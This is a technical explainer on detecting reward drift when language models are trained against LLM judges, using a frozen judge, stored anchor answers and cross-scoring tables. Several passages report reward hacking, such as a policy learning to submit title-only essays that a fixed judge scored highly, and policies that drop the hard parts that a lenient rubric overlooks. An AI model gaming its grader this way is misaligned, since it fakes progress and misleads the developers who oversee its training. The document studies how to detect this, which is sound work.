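# Measuring reward drift with a frozen language-model judge

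## Language-model judges as a source of reward, and why their scores drift

Developers often train a language model by having a second model grade its answers, then reinforcing the answers that get high grades. The grades usually go up, but the answers don't always improve and sometimes get worse. Reward drift is a change during training in the quality that a given grade stands for. For example, an answer that gets an 8 late in training might have gotten a 6 at the start. One way to look for drift is to keep another grader unchanged throughout training and compare its grades with the first grader's.

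Reinforcement learning trains a language model in a loop. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. A judge scores the answer, and that score is the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights (the billions of numbers that determine what it writes) to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, and the loop repeats. Several systems below use the algorithm GRPO, in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt and each answer's effect on training depends on how far its score is above or below the group's average. Developers periodically save copies of the policy, called checkpoints. A judge that changes during the run has checkpoints too.

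### Judges, rubrics and scores

If a mathematics problem has an answer key, a few lines of code can judge the answer. Essays and medical advice have no answer key, so the score has to come from people or from a model that stands in for them.

The older stand-in is the preference model. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns from their choices to score any single answer. The usual formula gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$, where $r$ is the model's score and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding 2 to every score would fit the human choices exactly as well, so the level of the scores has no meaning by itself. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard recipe, in which developers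 train the preference model, freeze it, and then train the policy against it.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions to grade. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes how its scores, based on criteria that people wrote, can steer training. The judge's known weaknesses also carry over into training. According to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), these judges can favour models similar to themselves and occasionally make up criteria.

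Judges score in two ways. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one answer and returns a number. Yuan and colleagues used a prompt that awards up to five points, starting with one for relevance and one for covering a substantial part of the question, and ending with one for an expert answer with nothing superfluous. In pairwise scoring, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one. The order of the answers can affect the verdict, so when Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4 for pairwise tests, they ran each pair in both orders and counted a disagreement as a tie. Drift in a mean score applies to pointwise scoring, because a pairwise win rate can rise over time only if it is measured against a fixed opponent.

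Many judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the judge decide whether the answer meets each criterion, add up the weights of the criteria met, and divide by the highest total an answer could reach. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for a warning about a drug interaction, and −2 for a made-up citation. An answer with the correct dose and a made-up citation but no warning would score (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375.

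Two more terms describe what happens to the policy. KL divergence measures how far it has moved from its starting version. For a prompt $x$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\left[\log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\right],$$

that is, the average, over answers $y$ from the current policy $\pi_t$, of how much more likely the current policy makes its answer than the starting policy $\pi_0$ did. It is zero at the start. Developers often subtract a small multiple of it from the training objective to keep the policy from wandering too far, but a policy can cover the same distance towards better answers or towards worse ones. Reward hacking is the bad case, in which the policy learns shortcuts that raise its score without making the answers any better.

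### How a live judge changes during training

The live judge is the one whose scores currently serve as the training reward. In the standard recipe it never changes, which several groups see as a defect. Ding and colleagues argue that fixed criteria become less useful as training proceeds. Early on, hardly any answer satisfies a strict rubric, so scores are low across the board. Later, nearly every answer satisfies it, and the scores no longer separate a good answer from a slightly better one. Yuan and colleagues add that a frozen preference model cannot improve while the policy does.

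The most thorough way to let a judge move is to make it the same model as the policy. In self-rewarding training, Yuan and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write four answers to each prompt and then score its own answers from 0 to 5, three times each, taking the average. The highest and lowest scorers formed a pair. Direct preference optimisation, a method that learns straight from such pairs, then produced the next model, which judged the next round. Nothing in these rounds trained the judging separately. It changed because the same weights write the answers and grade them. (Meta-Rewarding, a successor that the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes, trains the judging as well.)

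This side effect can seriously damage a judge's scoring, at least in image generators. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) trained a model that both draws images and scores how well they match the prompt. They blocked the direct route by which the reward could alter the scoring, but the scoring still changed through the shared weights. Over training, the judge's reliability in ranking good images above bad ones in a fixed set fell from 0.812 to 0.630, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a frozen copy did the scoring, its reliability stayed at 0.812.

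Changing the rubric can change a judge's scores without changing its weights. In *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), a generator writes a rubric $r$ for each question $q$, and a small judge model $J$ scores the answer $a$ against it: $s = J(q, r, a)$. The judge has 1.7 billion parameters, and its weights stay fixed. The generator trains in alternation with the policy, and most of its reward depends on how far the judge, using its rubric, scores a preferred answer above a dispreferred one. No person supplies these preferences. One source of pairs matches the policy's current answer with one from an earlier training step and counts the later answer as better. This rule is reasonable while the policy is improving, but if the policy has started to pad its answers, the same rule favours rubrics that give credit for padding.

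Li and colleagues call their judge frozen, and its weights are fixed. However, the same answer to the same question can get different scores early and late in the run, because $r$ has changed. They also call the rubric generator frozen while only the policy trains. The term "frozen" is therefore unclear unless one specifies which part is frozen. Measuring drift requires a judge that is frozen in a strict sense, meaning that its weights, instructions (including rubrics) and settings stay the same for the whole run, and its scores never serve as reward.

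EvoRubrics, by Ding and colleagues, works on a shorter cycle. Within each training step, the policy writes several answers, a generator writes several rubrics, and a frozen judge model scores every answer against every rubric. The policy's reward is its answer's average score across the rubrics. A rubric earns reward partly for spreading the answers' scores apart and partly for resembling a rubric written in advance, though one variant drops the second requirement. A generator trained this way will tend to abandon criteria that every answer already meets, so the live score could stay flat while the policy improves.

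*Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta Policy Optimization, a method that revises the judge's prompt at intervals. Another model reads a sample of the policy's answers with their scores, checks the scoring prompt for loopholes, and rewrites it with more criteria and finer point ranges.

| System | What moves in the live judge | What stays fixed | How often it moves |
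|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding training, Yuan and colleagues | Weights, shared with the policy | Scoring prompt | Each training round |
| EvoLM, Li and colleagues | Rubrics | Weights of the small judge model | In alternating phases of 50 steps |
| EvoRubrics, Ding and colleagues | Rubrics | Judge model (DeepSeek-V3.2) | Every training step |
| Meta Policy Optimization, Kim and colleagues | Scoring prompt | Weights of the judge | Every 10 batches, in the essay experiment |

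In *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), the judge is a separate reward model that developers keep fine-tuning on its own judgements, filtered for consistency with the outcome. A judge can also change without anyone on the project choosing to change it. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studies judges that companies rent through an online interface, where the provider may swap the model or edit its prompt unannounced. In a test with two real Gemini versions, the replacement judge was slightly more lenient on items whose human labels had not changed. Li's work is about monitoring finished products, but the same change could happen during a training run that uses a rented judge.

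Human ratings drift too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site for rating chatbots, judged unchanged models steadily more harshly from 2023 to 2024.

### What a rise from 6 to 8 can mean

Suppose the mean live score rises from 6 to 8 over a run. The answers may have improved. The judge may have become more lenient, so that the old answers would now also get an 8. The policy may also have moved towards the kinds of answer that the judge overrates, which would raise the score even if the judge hadn't changed. All three can happen in the same run.

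There is outside evidence that self-rewarding training produced real improvement. With GPT-4 as the judge, which supplied none of the reward, the third model's answers won 47.7% of comparisons against the second's, lost 12.5%, and tied in the rest. The models' own scores could not have shown this, because each round had a different grader.

The reward curves in Meta Policy Optimization are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues point out that the curves rise partly because the rewritten prompts have higher maximum scores. They also scored 1,000 essays with prompts from different stages of training, dividing each score by the maximum available. The essays tended to score higher under early prompts than under late ones. So the raw reward rose even though the judge was getting stricter.

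The same researchers also found reward hacking with a judge that did not change. They gave a 72-billion-parameter judge an essay-scoring prompt written by experts and kept it fixed. The policy learned to submit essays containing only a title, and these often scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Two repeat runs also failed. In head-to-head comparisons by GPT-4o, the resulting policy rated well below the same model before any training (706 against 889, on a scale like the one used for chess players).

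Most exploitation is probably less blatant than that. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that give credit for a generic statement when the rubric requires a specific fact or action. Answers that leave out the hard part then lose no reward, so over many updates the policy can learn to leave it out.

A lenient judge does not necessarily harm training. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so adding a point to every answer's score raises the logged mean reward but leaves the updates unchanged. If the judge adds a point only to padded answers, it changes what the policy learns, though the chart of mean reward can look the same in both cases.

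One obvious check is to score answers to held-out prompts, which the policy never trained on. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that scores on such prompts rose along with the training scores, which is decent evidence that the gains go beyond the training prompts. But the same judge scored both sets, so the check can't rule out that the policy learned a trick that raises this judge's scores on any prompt. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point about human approval that failures in training and evaluation will be correlated if the same signal drives both.

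Another check is to test judges on a benchmark beforehand and pick an accurate one. *EvoRS* (2026) reviews evidence that accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not carry over reliably once the policy starts to write different ones. In EvoLM's experiments, a conventional preference model scored 86.4% on a test of judging ability, while EvoLM's rubrics with the small judge scored 46.0%. Yet the policy trained on the preference model averaged 59.7% on twelve downstream benchmarks, against 69.3% for the policy trained with EvoLM's rubrics. Little of that difference comes from letting the rubrics change as the policy trains. When the researchers trained the rubric generator first and then froze it, the policy still reached 68.3%.

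Developers can measure drift directly on tasks that have an answer key. Every run in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) logged whether each of 25,600 sampled answers was correct, and the average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy, so drift is not inevitable. But a language-model judge is least needed on tasks with an answer key.

The proposed remedy for this drift is a frozen judge that re-scores every checkpoint's answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a similar precaution in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They had one outside model, GPT-4o-mini, score the answers from all rounds of self-rewarding training so that differences in the judges' ability would not distort the comparison. The gap to watch is the mean live-judge score minus the mean frozen-judge score on the same answers from the same checkpoint. If the live score rises from 6 to 8 while the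 frozen score rises from 6 to 6.5, the gap grows from 0 to 1.5. That increase may reflect both a change in the judge and a policy that has learned the judge's weak spots.

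## How the frozen-judge measurement is run

Most of the work comes before training starts. A developer first chooses the frozen judge. It can be an early copy, which is a saved starting version of the live judge, or an external judge, which comes from a different model or different data. The choice has to come first because a developer who has already seen the reward curve might pick a judge that happens to agree with it. The rest of the procedure looks like this:

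```
before training:
    frozen = judge with fixed weights, prompt, rubrics, settings, parser
    P      = 500 prompts that training never uses
    A      = 100 stored answers
    a0     = frozen scores for A

every k training steps:
    a = frozen scores for A
    if mean(a - a0) is larger than noise allows:
        stop: the frozen judge has changed
    for each prompt i in P:
        y[i] = answer sampled from the current checkpoint
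        L[i] = live judge's score for y[i]
        F[i] = frozen judge's score for y[i]
        d[i] = L[i] - F[i]
    record mean(L), mean(F), gap = mean(d)
    save every y[i], L[i], F[i] and d[i]
```

The live judge scores with the weights, prompt and rubrics it has at that step, since the aim is to measure the reward the policy gets then. If the rubrics change during training, as in EvoRubrics, the developer has to save them with the checkpoint.

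### What has to stay fixed

Small changes in the wording of the judge's prompt can change the scores a lot. Li used a stricter prompt that told one Gemini judge to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to give the lower mark when unsure. Average scores for summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the criterion. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges on software tool use, reports a prompt effect of more than 5 percentage points for one pairing of judge and answering model. Changing the randomness setting moved a judge's results by at most 0.6 points. The prompt effect varied across pairings, so researchers can't measure it once and subtract it from every result.

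The layout of the rubric also affects the scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had judges mark the same Brazilian school essays twice, once with a single overall score and once with five separate scores added up. This change alone shifted the average score by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge.

The decoding settings control how the judge uses its probabilities to choose each token (a word or piece of a word). The main setting is temperature. At 0 the judge always picks the most likely token, and higher values let it pick less likely ones. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored each of 30 answers five times. The typical spread of the five scores (their standard deviation) was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.

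Temperature 0 doesn't make a judge fully repeatable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often verdicts flip when a judge is given the same question again. Moving from temperature 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic for each one. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. Some models can't be run at temperature 0. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) graded the notebooks of 23 students five times each. With GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, 65.2% of the students got the same total every time. With GPT-5, which the study could run only at temperature 1, 13.0% did.

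Averages are much steadier than single scores. Sunkavalli compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 for eleven judges, and no judge's average changed by more than 9 points out of 1,000. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that the average marking error on 1,151 physics questions hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 0.8. So a frozen judge with some randomness is usable for a mean over hundreds of answers, though its score for any single answer is less reliable.

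A developer also needs to choose the parser, the code that extracts the score from the judge's reply, in advance. Judges sometimes return a score that the scale doesn't allow. Sunkavalli decided beforehand to move such scores to the nearest allowed value, and kept the originals. A developer also needs a rule for replies with no readable score. If the parser silently drops them, and long answers cause more of them, the mean score will shift as the policy's answers get longer. The safest rule is to exclude the answer from both judges' results and record how many answers were excluded.

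### Why both judges must score the same answers

The live judge and the frozen judge should score the same answers to the held-out prompts, so that the difference between their mean scores reflects only their disagreement. The reward logged at each training step can't replace the live judge's score on those answers, because it comes from the training prompts, on which the policy may do better for reasons unrelated to reward drift. Subtracting the frozen judge's held-out mean from the logged reward would mix that advantage with the disagreement between the judges. The same problem arises if each judge scores its own fresh batch of answers to the held-out prompts, because one batch may be better.

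Sharing the answers also cuts the noise. For live score $L$ and frozen score $F$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(L - F) = \mathrm{Var}(L) + \mathrm{Var}(F) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(L, F).$$

The last term is zero when the judges score unrelated answers. It is usually large when they score the same answers, since both tend to give good answers high scores. Suppose each judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the two sets have a correlation of 0.68. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of 2 points on shared answers and about 3.5 on separate ones, so separate answers would need a sample about three times as large for the same precision.

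The held-out prompts need checking for overlap with the training data. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept only 368 of the 703 prompts in one test set because the others also occurred in training. The policy should answer at its usual temperature. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under study and can add variation between questions.

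The first gap is a baseline, and its size is not very informative. Sunkavalli's twelve judges differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 in their average score for the same essays, although all twelve correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. An external judge may therefore start a point or two away from the live judge without any drift. If the frozen judge is an early copy of the live judge, the two are identical at the start, so the first gap should be close to zero. If it isn't, they probably differ in their prompts, settings or parsers.

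The individual differences are worth keeping because different patterns can produce the same gap. A gap of 0.5 could mean the live judge gives every answer half a point more, or it gives 50 answers out of 500 five points more. In the second case, someone can read the 50 answers. Labeling prompts by topic also helps. In Li's simulations, a test that pooled all topics never detected a mild fall in quality confined to one topic, but separate tests for each topic did.

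### How much of a change is noise

Suppose there are 500 prompts, the policy writes one answer to each, and the per-answer difference has a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the gap, which is roughly how far it would move with a different draw of prompts and answers, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 0.09.$$

A comparison between two checkpoints has noise from both. If each checkpoint gets its own random set of prompts, the standard error of the change is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.09 \approx 0.13$, and the change has to exceed $1.96 \times 0.13 \approx 0.25$ points to be statistically significant at the 95% confidence level. A rise from 0 to 1.5 is well above that threshold, but a rise from 0.3 to 0.5 is below it and could easily be chance.

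Reusing the same prompts usually lowers this threshold. The judges disagree on some prompts at every checkpoint, perhaps because the live judge always scores legal questions higher than the frozen judge does, and this constant disagreement cancels when $d$ is compared between checkpoints on the same prompts. The correct standard error is the standard deviation of the 500 per-prompt changes in $d$, divided by $\sqrt{500}$.

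How much this helps depends on where the noise comes from. Suppose half of the variance in $d$ comes from stable differences between prompts and half from the luck of which answer the policy happens to write, and suppose that any real change is equally large on every prompt. The smallest change that stands out is then:

| | One answer per prompt | Four answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts at each checkpoint | 0.25 | 0.20 |
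| Same prompts at each checkpoint | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Real evaluations may benefit even more from averaging. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that when two models answer the same questions, the noise from sampling answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. In one example, two training runs that started from the same checkpoint were tested on the same 500 programming problems. Comparing them problem by problem gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

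Because every checkpoint uses the same 500 prompts, a curve of the gap can look smooth and still depend on which prompts were chosen. Wang makes this point about training curves in general. The spread of the per-prompt changes reveals this dependence. If the whole rise comes from 20 prompts, both the spread and the standard error will be large.

Five questions about the same document give less information than five unrelated questions, so the standard error should account for related prompts. Miller found that this could make it three times larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. These calculations don't measure whether either judge is right. Sunkavalli found that repeated scoring made a judge's average more stable without bringing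 it closer to the human scores.

### When the frozen judge changes anyway

A judge model hosted by an outside provider may not stay frozen. The provider may swap the model, edit its prompt, compress it to save money, or change the software that runs it. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), behaviour can change even while the provider considers the model the same.

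In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues measured how often hosted models change. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 models every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the models, or about 0.86 per model per year. At that rate, a hosted judge would have roughly a 7% chance of changing during a month-long training run. The rate varied a lot by provider, and none of the 19 OpenAI models showed a change. The rate is uncertain because no provider confirmed a specific change, and some of the suspected changes may have been in hardware or software, with little effect on scores.

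Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public, so choosing an open model doesn't solve the problem if another company runs it. Running downloaded weights on one's own machines mostly solves it, provided the software stays the same too.

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on one hosting platform, and the average score changed in all five. The largest change was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, where scores fell by 133 points out of 1,000. An upgrade of Amazon's Nova Lite raised scores by 125. These were openly different versions, so the results suggest how much a silent swap could change scores, but not how often silent swaps occur. A version can also become unavailable. Partway through the study, the provider cut off Sunkavalli's access to Claude Sonnet 4, so that model never scored the English essays.

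The remedy is to store a set of old answers and have the frozen judge re-score them at every check. The answers don't change, so apart from run-to-run noise, their scores can move only if the judge has changed. Sunkavalli estimated that re-scoring 20 essays and comparing each new score with the old one would detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, a shift of 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

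Developers can run cheaper alarms between checks. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that their hourly check costs 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that works when the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, by looking for prompts on which a tiny change in the model greatly alters the reply. These alarms don't measure how far the scores have moved, so developers still need the stored answers for that.

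Li tested a version of this remedy in *Who Drifted*, the study of judges that monitor finished products. Li set aside up to 200 fixed items, called anchors, that had human ratings. In the main set-up, the current judge re-scored one randomly chosen anchor for every five ordinary items. A running test compared how far the judge's scores were from the human ratings with how far they had been at the start.

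Li then replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through each simulated run. The test detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on a dataset of assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on a dataset of summaries. No criterion's average score moved by more than about 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. Detection depended heavily on the number of anchors and how often the judge re-scored them. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring per 20 items, the test detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

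A developer who only wants to know whether the frozen judge has changed can store the anchor answers without human ratings. Each anchor's rating is fixed, so subtracting the starting distance from the current one cancels the rating and leaves the average change in the judge's own score. If the judge has changed, the ratings can show whether the new version is closer to people's judgements or further away.

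Frequent checking can also cause false alarms. Li tried the common practice of running an ordinary significance test (a z-test) on the most recent scores every time a new one arrives. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one grows as the test is repeated. On streams in which nothing had changed, this practice raised a false alarm 75% of the time for assistant answers and 67% for summaries, compared with about 3% for Li's own test. Li's test works like a series of fair bets that the judge has changed, and it raises an alarm when the winnings reach twenty times the stake. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance of that ever happening is at most one in twenty, however often the scores are checked.

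The gap has the same problem, because a run with 30 checks has 30 chances to cross the 0.25 threshold by luck. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79%. In practice the chance is lower because the checks share a baseline, but it is still well above 5%. A simple fix is to set the number of checks beforehand and divide the 5% false-alarm rate among them. With 30 checks, this raises the threshold in the example from 0.25 to about 0.40.

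If the stored answers show that the frozen judge has changed, every later gap includes that change. The developer could subtract the average shift, but Sunkavalli found that such corrections don't remove the two versions' disagreements about particular essays. It is cleaner to have one judge that is still available re-score the saved answers from every checkpoint. This is the main reason to save the answers as well as the scores. Stored answers from the start of training may not reveal a change in the judge that affects only the kind of answer the policy writes later, so it makes sense to add a few answers from each checkpoint to the set.

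### What the measurement costs

A strong judge is often too expensive to supply the reward but affordable for occasional checks. Yang and colleagues used a frozen judge that cost twenty times as much per input token as the live one, and ran it every 20 steps.

Li's stronger judge cost $0.00156 per call, for about 600 tokens of input and 30 of output, so scoring 500 answers would cost about 78 cents. Thirty such checks, each also re-scoring 100 stored answers, would cost about $28. Using the same judge to supply the reward for a run of 600 steps, with 1,024 answers per step, would cost about $960. Longer work costs much more to judge. *Beyond Unit Tests* reports a cost of 11 cents per student for grading notebooks with GPT-4.1, and at that rate 500 answers would cost $55 per check.

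If developers check less often, a failure that begins just after one check can go unnoticed for longer. They can partly make up for this by saving checkpoints more often than they score them. If the gap jumps between steps 200 and 300, they can sample answers from the checkpoints in between to find when the rise began.

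## What the gap between two judges is made of

The gap can grow because the live judge has changed, the policy has changed, or both. A developer can separate these causes by also scoring the saved answers with the live judge as it was before training.

Write $s(J, P)$ for the mean score that judge $J$ gives to policy $P$'s answers to the held-out prompts. $L_0$ and $L_t$ are the live judge at the start and now, $F$ is the frozen judge, and $P_0$ and $P_t$ are the policy at the start and now. The gap was $s(L_0,P_0) - s(F,P_0)$ at the start and is now $s(L_t,P_t) - s(F,P_t)$, so it has changed by

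$$\Delta = [s(L_t,P_t) - s(L_0,P_0)] - [s(F,P_t) - s(F,P_0)].$$

Adding and subtracting $s(L_0,P_t)$, the score that the original live judge gives today's answers, splits the change in two:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{s(L_t,P_t) - s(L_0,P_t)}_{\text{judge change}} + \underbrace{[s(L_0,P_t) - s(L_0,P_0)] - [s(F,P_t) - s(F,P_0)]}_{\text{excess gain}}$$

Judge change compares the old and new versions of the live judge on the same answers. Excess gain is how much more the policy improved on the original live judge's scores than on the frozen judge's. Both judges stay as they were at the start, so only the policy changes.

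In an invented example, the live judge gave the starting policy 5.0 and now gives the current policy 8.4, while the frozen judge gives them 4.6 and 5.2. The gap between the judges has therefore grown by 2.8, from 0.4 to 3.2. The original version of the live judge gives the current policy's answers 7.1. Of the 2.8, judge change accounts for 8.4 − 7.1 = 1.3, and excess gain accounts for (7.1 − 5.0) − (5.2 − 4.6) = 1.5.

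Judge change can be an improvement. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a system that trains a question writer, a policy and a judge together. The researchers tested the judge from every round on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Its accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, with the largest gains on hard pairs, where a judge that prefers surface polish picks the wrong answer. But in the image experiment by Chen and Pan, the judge got much worse at ranking images. The size of the judge change doesn't show whether the judge improved, because a judge can become more lenient or stricter for good or bad reasons.

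Judge change can also hide excess gain. The rewritten prompts in Meta Policy Optimization made the judge stricter about the same essays. If the live judge in the example had become stricter and now gave today's answers 5.6, judge change would be −1.5 and excess gain would still be 1.5. The two would cancel, leaving the gap at its starting value of 0.4.

### What each kind of frozen judge can detect

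If the frozen judge is an early copy, $F = L_0$ and excess gain is always zero, because the two bracketed differences are the same. The gap then equals judge change, which is 1.3 in the example. Suppose the live judge overrated long answers from the start and the policy has learned to write long answers. The early copy overrates them too, so the gap doesn't reveal this failure, however bad it gets. An early copy can reveal exploitation only of errors the live judge has picked up since the start, and these appear as judge change.

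If the live judge never changes, judge change is zero and an early copy is identical to the live judge. Only an external judge can then produce a gap beyond noise, and that gap measures only excess gain. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a fixed live judge and an external one in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used one model as the reward and the other as a check.

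A developer whose live judge changes can run both kinds of frozen judge, which takes one extra score per answer. The early copy gives judge change directly, and the external judge gives the full change in the gap. Subtracting the first from the second gives excess gain.

The early copy has to include whatever part of the live judge changes. In EvoLM, by Li and colleagues, that part is the rubric generator, so the developer has to save either its starting version or the rubrics that version wrote for the held-out prompts.

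### The cross-scoring table

If the developer saves several versions of both the live judge and the policy, every judge can score every policy. The table below extends the invented example to four checkpoints.

| Judge | Policy at step 0 | Policy at step 200 | Policy at step 400 | Policy at step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live judge, step 0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Live judge, step 200 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
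| Live judge, step 400 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Live judge, step 600 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| External frozen judge | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 |

The policy changes across each row while the judge stays the same, and the judge changes down each column of live-judge scores while the answers stay the same. During the run, the developer would have seen the scores on the diagonal (5.0, 6.2, 7.4, 8.4), which mix both kinds of change.

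The judge change is 1.3 on today's answers (last column), but the judge became only 0.4 more lenient about the starting policy's answers (first column). The remaining 0.9 is extra leniency towards the kind of answer the policy writes now. The 0.9 deserves more attention than the 0.4, because GRPO cancels leniency that applies equally to every answer. But the 0.9 isn't proof of a fault, since a judge that had learned to recognise a real virtue of the new answers would produce the same number.

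The split between judge change and excess gain depends on which answers the developer uses to measure judge change. Today's answers give a judge change of 1.3 and an excess gain of 1.5. The starting answers give 0.4 and 2.4. Measuring each 200-step interval and adding up the results gives 1.0 and 1.8. Each pair adds up to 2.8, and no method is more correct than the others, so the developer should choose one before the run. Today's answers are the convenient choice because the calculation then needs only the original and current versions of the live judge.

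The number of scores needed for the full table grows quickly. This one takes 10,000 with 500 prompts, and thirty versions of the live judge scoring thirty policies would take 450,000. With 500 prompts, a difference of 0.1, such as the drop from 5.3 to 5.2 in the bottom row, is also too small to distinguish from noise.

### Precedents in co-evolution research

Researchers who evolve competing programs ran into the same problem in the 1990s. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller evolved simulated pursuers and evaders together. A pursuer's score depended on the evaders of its own generation, so a flat score could mean that both sides were improving or that neither was. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call charts of such scores over time "effectively meaningless" because the measure keeps changing. In their rock-paper-scissors example, if one population favours paper,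 the other evolves towards scissors, which pushes the first towards rock, and so on. Each side keeps adapting to its current opponents without getting better at the game.

Cliff and Miller's solution was to wait until the run had finished and then match the best individual of each generation against the best opponents from its own and every earlier generation. The results form a triangle, which they called a "current individual versus ancestral opponent" plot. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano's "master tournament" added the matches against later opponents, which completes the square. In the cross-scoring table, the triangle is the diagonal and the cells above it, where older judges score newer policies. The triangle includes the 7.1 needed to measure how the judge changed on today's answers. The 5.4 used to detect the extra leniency is below the diagonal, so it appears only in the full square.

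In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved block-shaped creatures for 500 generations by having them fight over a cube. To limit computation, they compared only about every tenth champion, which reduced the grid of contests to 50 by 50, a hundredth of its full size. Sampling misses brief events but preserves long-term trends, and reward drift is usually long-term.

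The closest precedent in machine learning comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) saved 20 checkpoints of each from one training run and had every discriminator judge every generator. A generator won whenever the discriminator misjudged an image. The matches included real images so that a discriminator couldn't earn the highest rating by calling everything fake. The generators' average win rates tracked training progress about as well as a standard measure of image quality did. A rating system designed for chess still worked without matches between distant checkpoints, but plain win rates didn't.

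Olsson and colleagues warn that these numbers are meaningful only within one tournament. The average of the live-judge rows in a cross-scoring table is limited in the same way, because saving more late judges would raise the average in the example even if the answers stayed the same.

Doing well against every earlier opponent also doesn't guarantee general progress. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment in which Nolfi and Floreano evolved some individuals against past champions as well as current ones. These individuals beat old opponents more reliably, but in some circumstances they lost to individuals evolved without past champions. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) therefore estimates general progress by using opponents from independent runs. An external judge has a similar role in the cross-scoring table, because all the live-judge rows come from one lineage and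 can rise together due to a shared weakness.

Reading the table by eye can also mislead. Cartlidge and Bullock looked at 22 published plots and found that ten were irregular patchworks, eight showed progress and four showed none. They showed that random drift can also produce the patchworks, which some researchers had read as evidence of cycling. They advise backing up such plots with evidence specific to the problem, which for language-model judges means reading some of the answers.

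The comparison fails in an important way because a judge's score of 8.4 can be wrong, whereas a pursuer either catches an evader or doesn't, and an image is either real or generated.

### Offsets, ranges and ceilings

If a frozen judge is always two points harsher than the live judge, the two points affect $s(F,P_0)$ and $s(F,P_t)$ equally and cancel when the developer computes the change in the gap. Yang and colleagues rely on this when they track how the gap changes and decline to interpret its size.

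An offset in the live judge cancels only if the live judge stays the same. This is a problem for preference models because the level of their scores is arbitrary. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), each round trains a new preference model whose scoring layer starts from random values, so the new model could score every answer three points higher without changing the differences between scores. The developer can remove such an offset by first subtracting each version's score for the starting policy's answers. In the example, this gives (8.4 − 5.4) − (7.1 − 5.0) = 0.9, the extra leniency found earlier.

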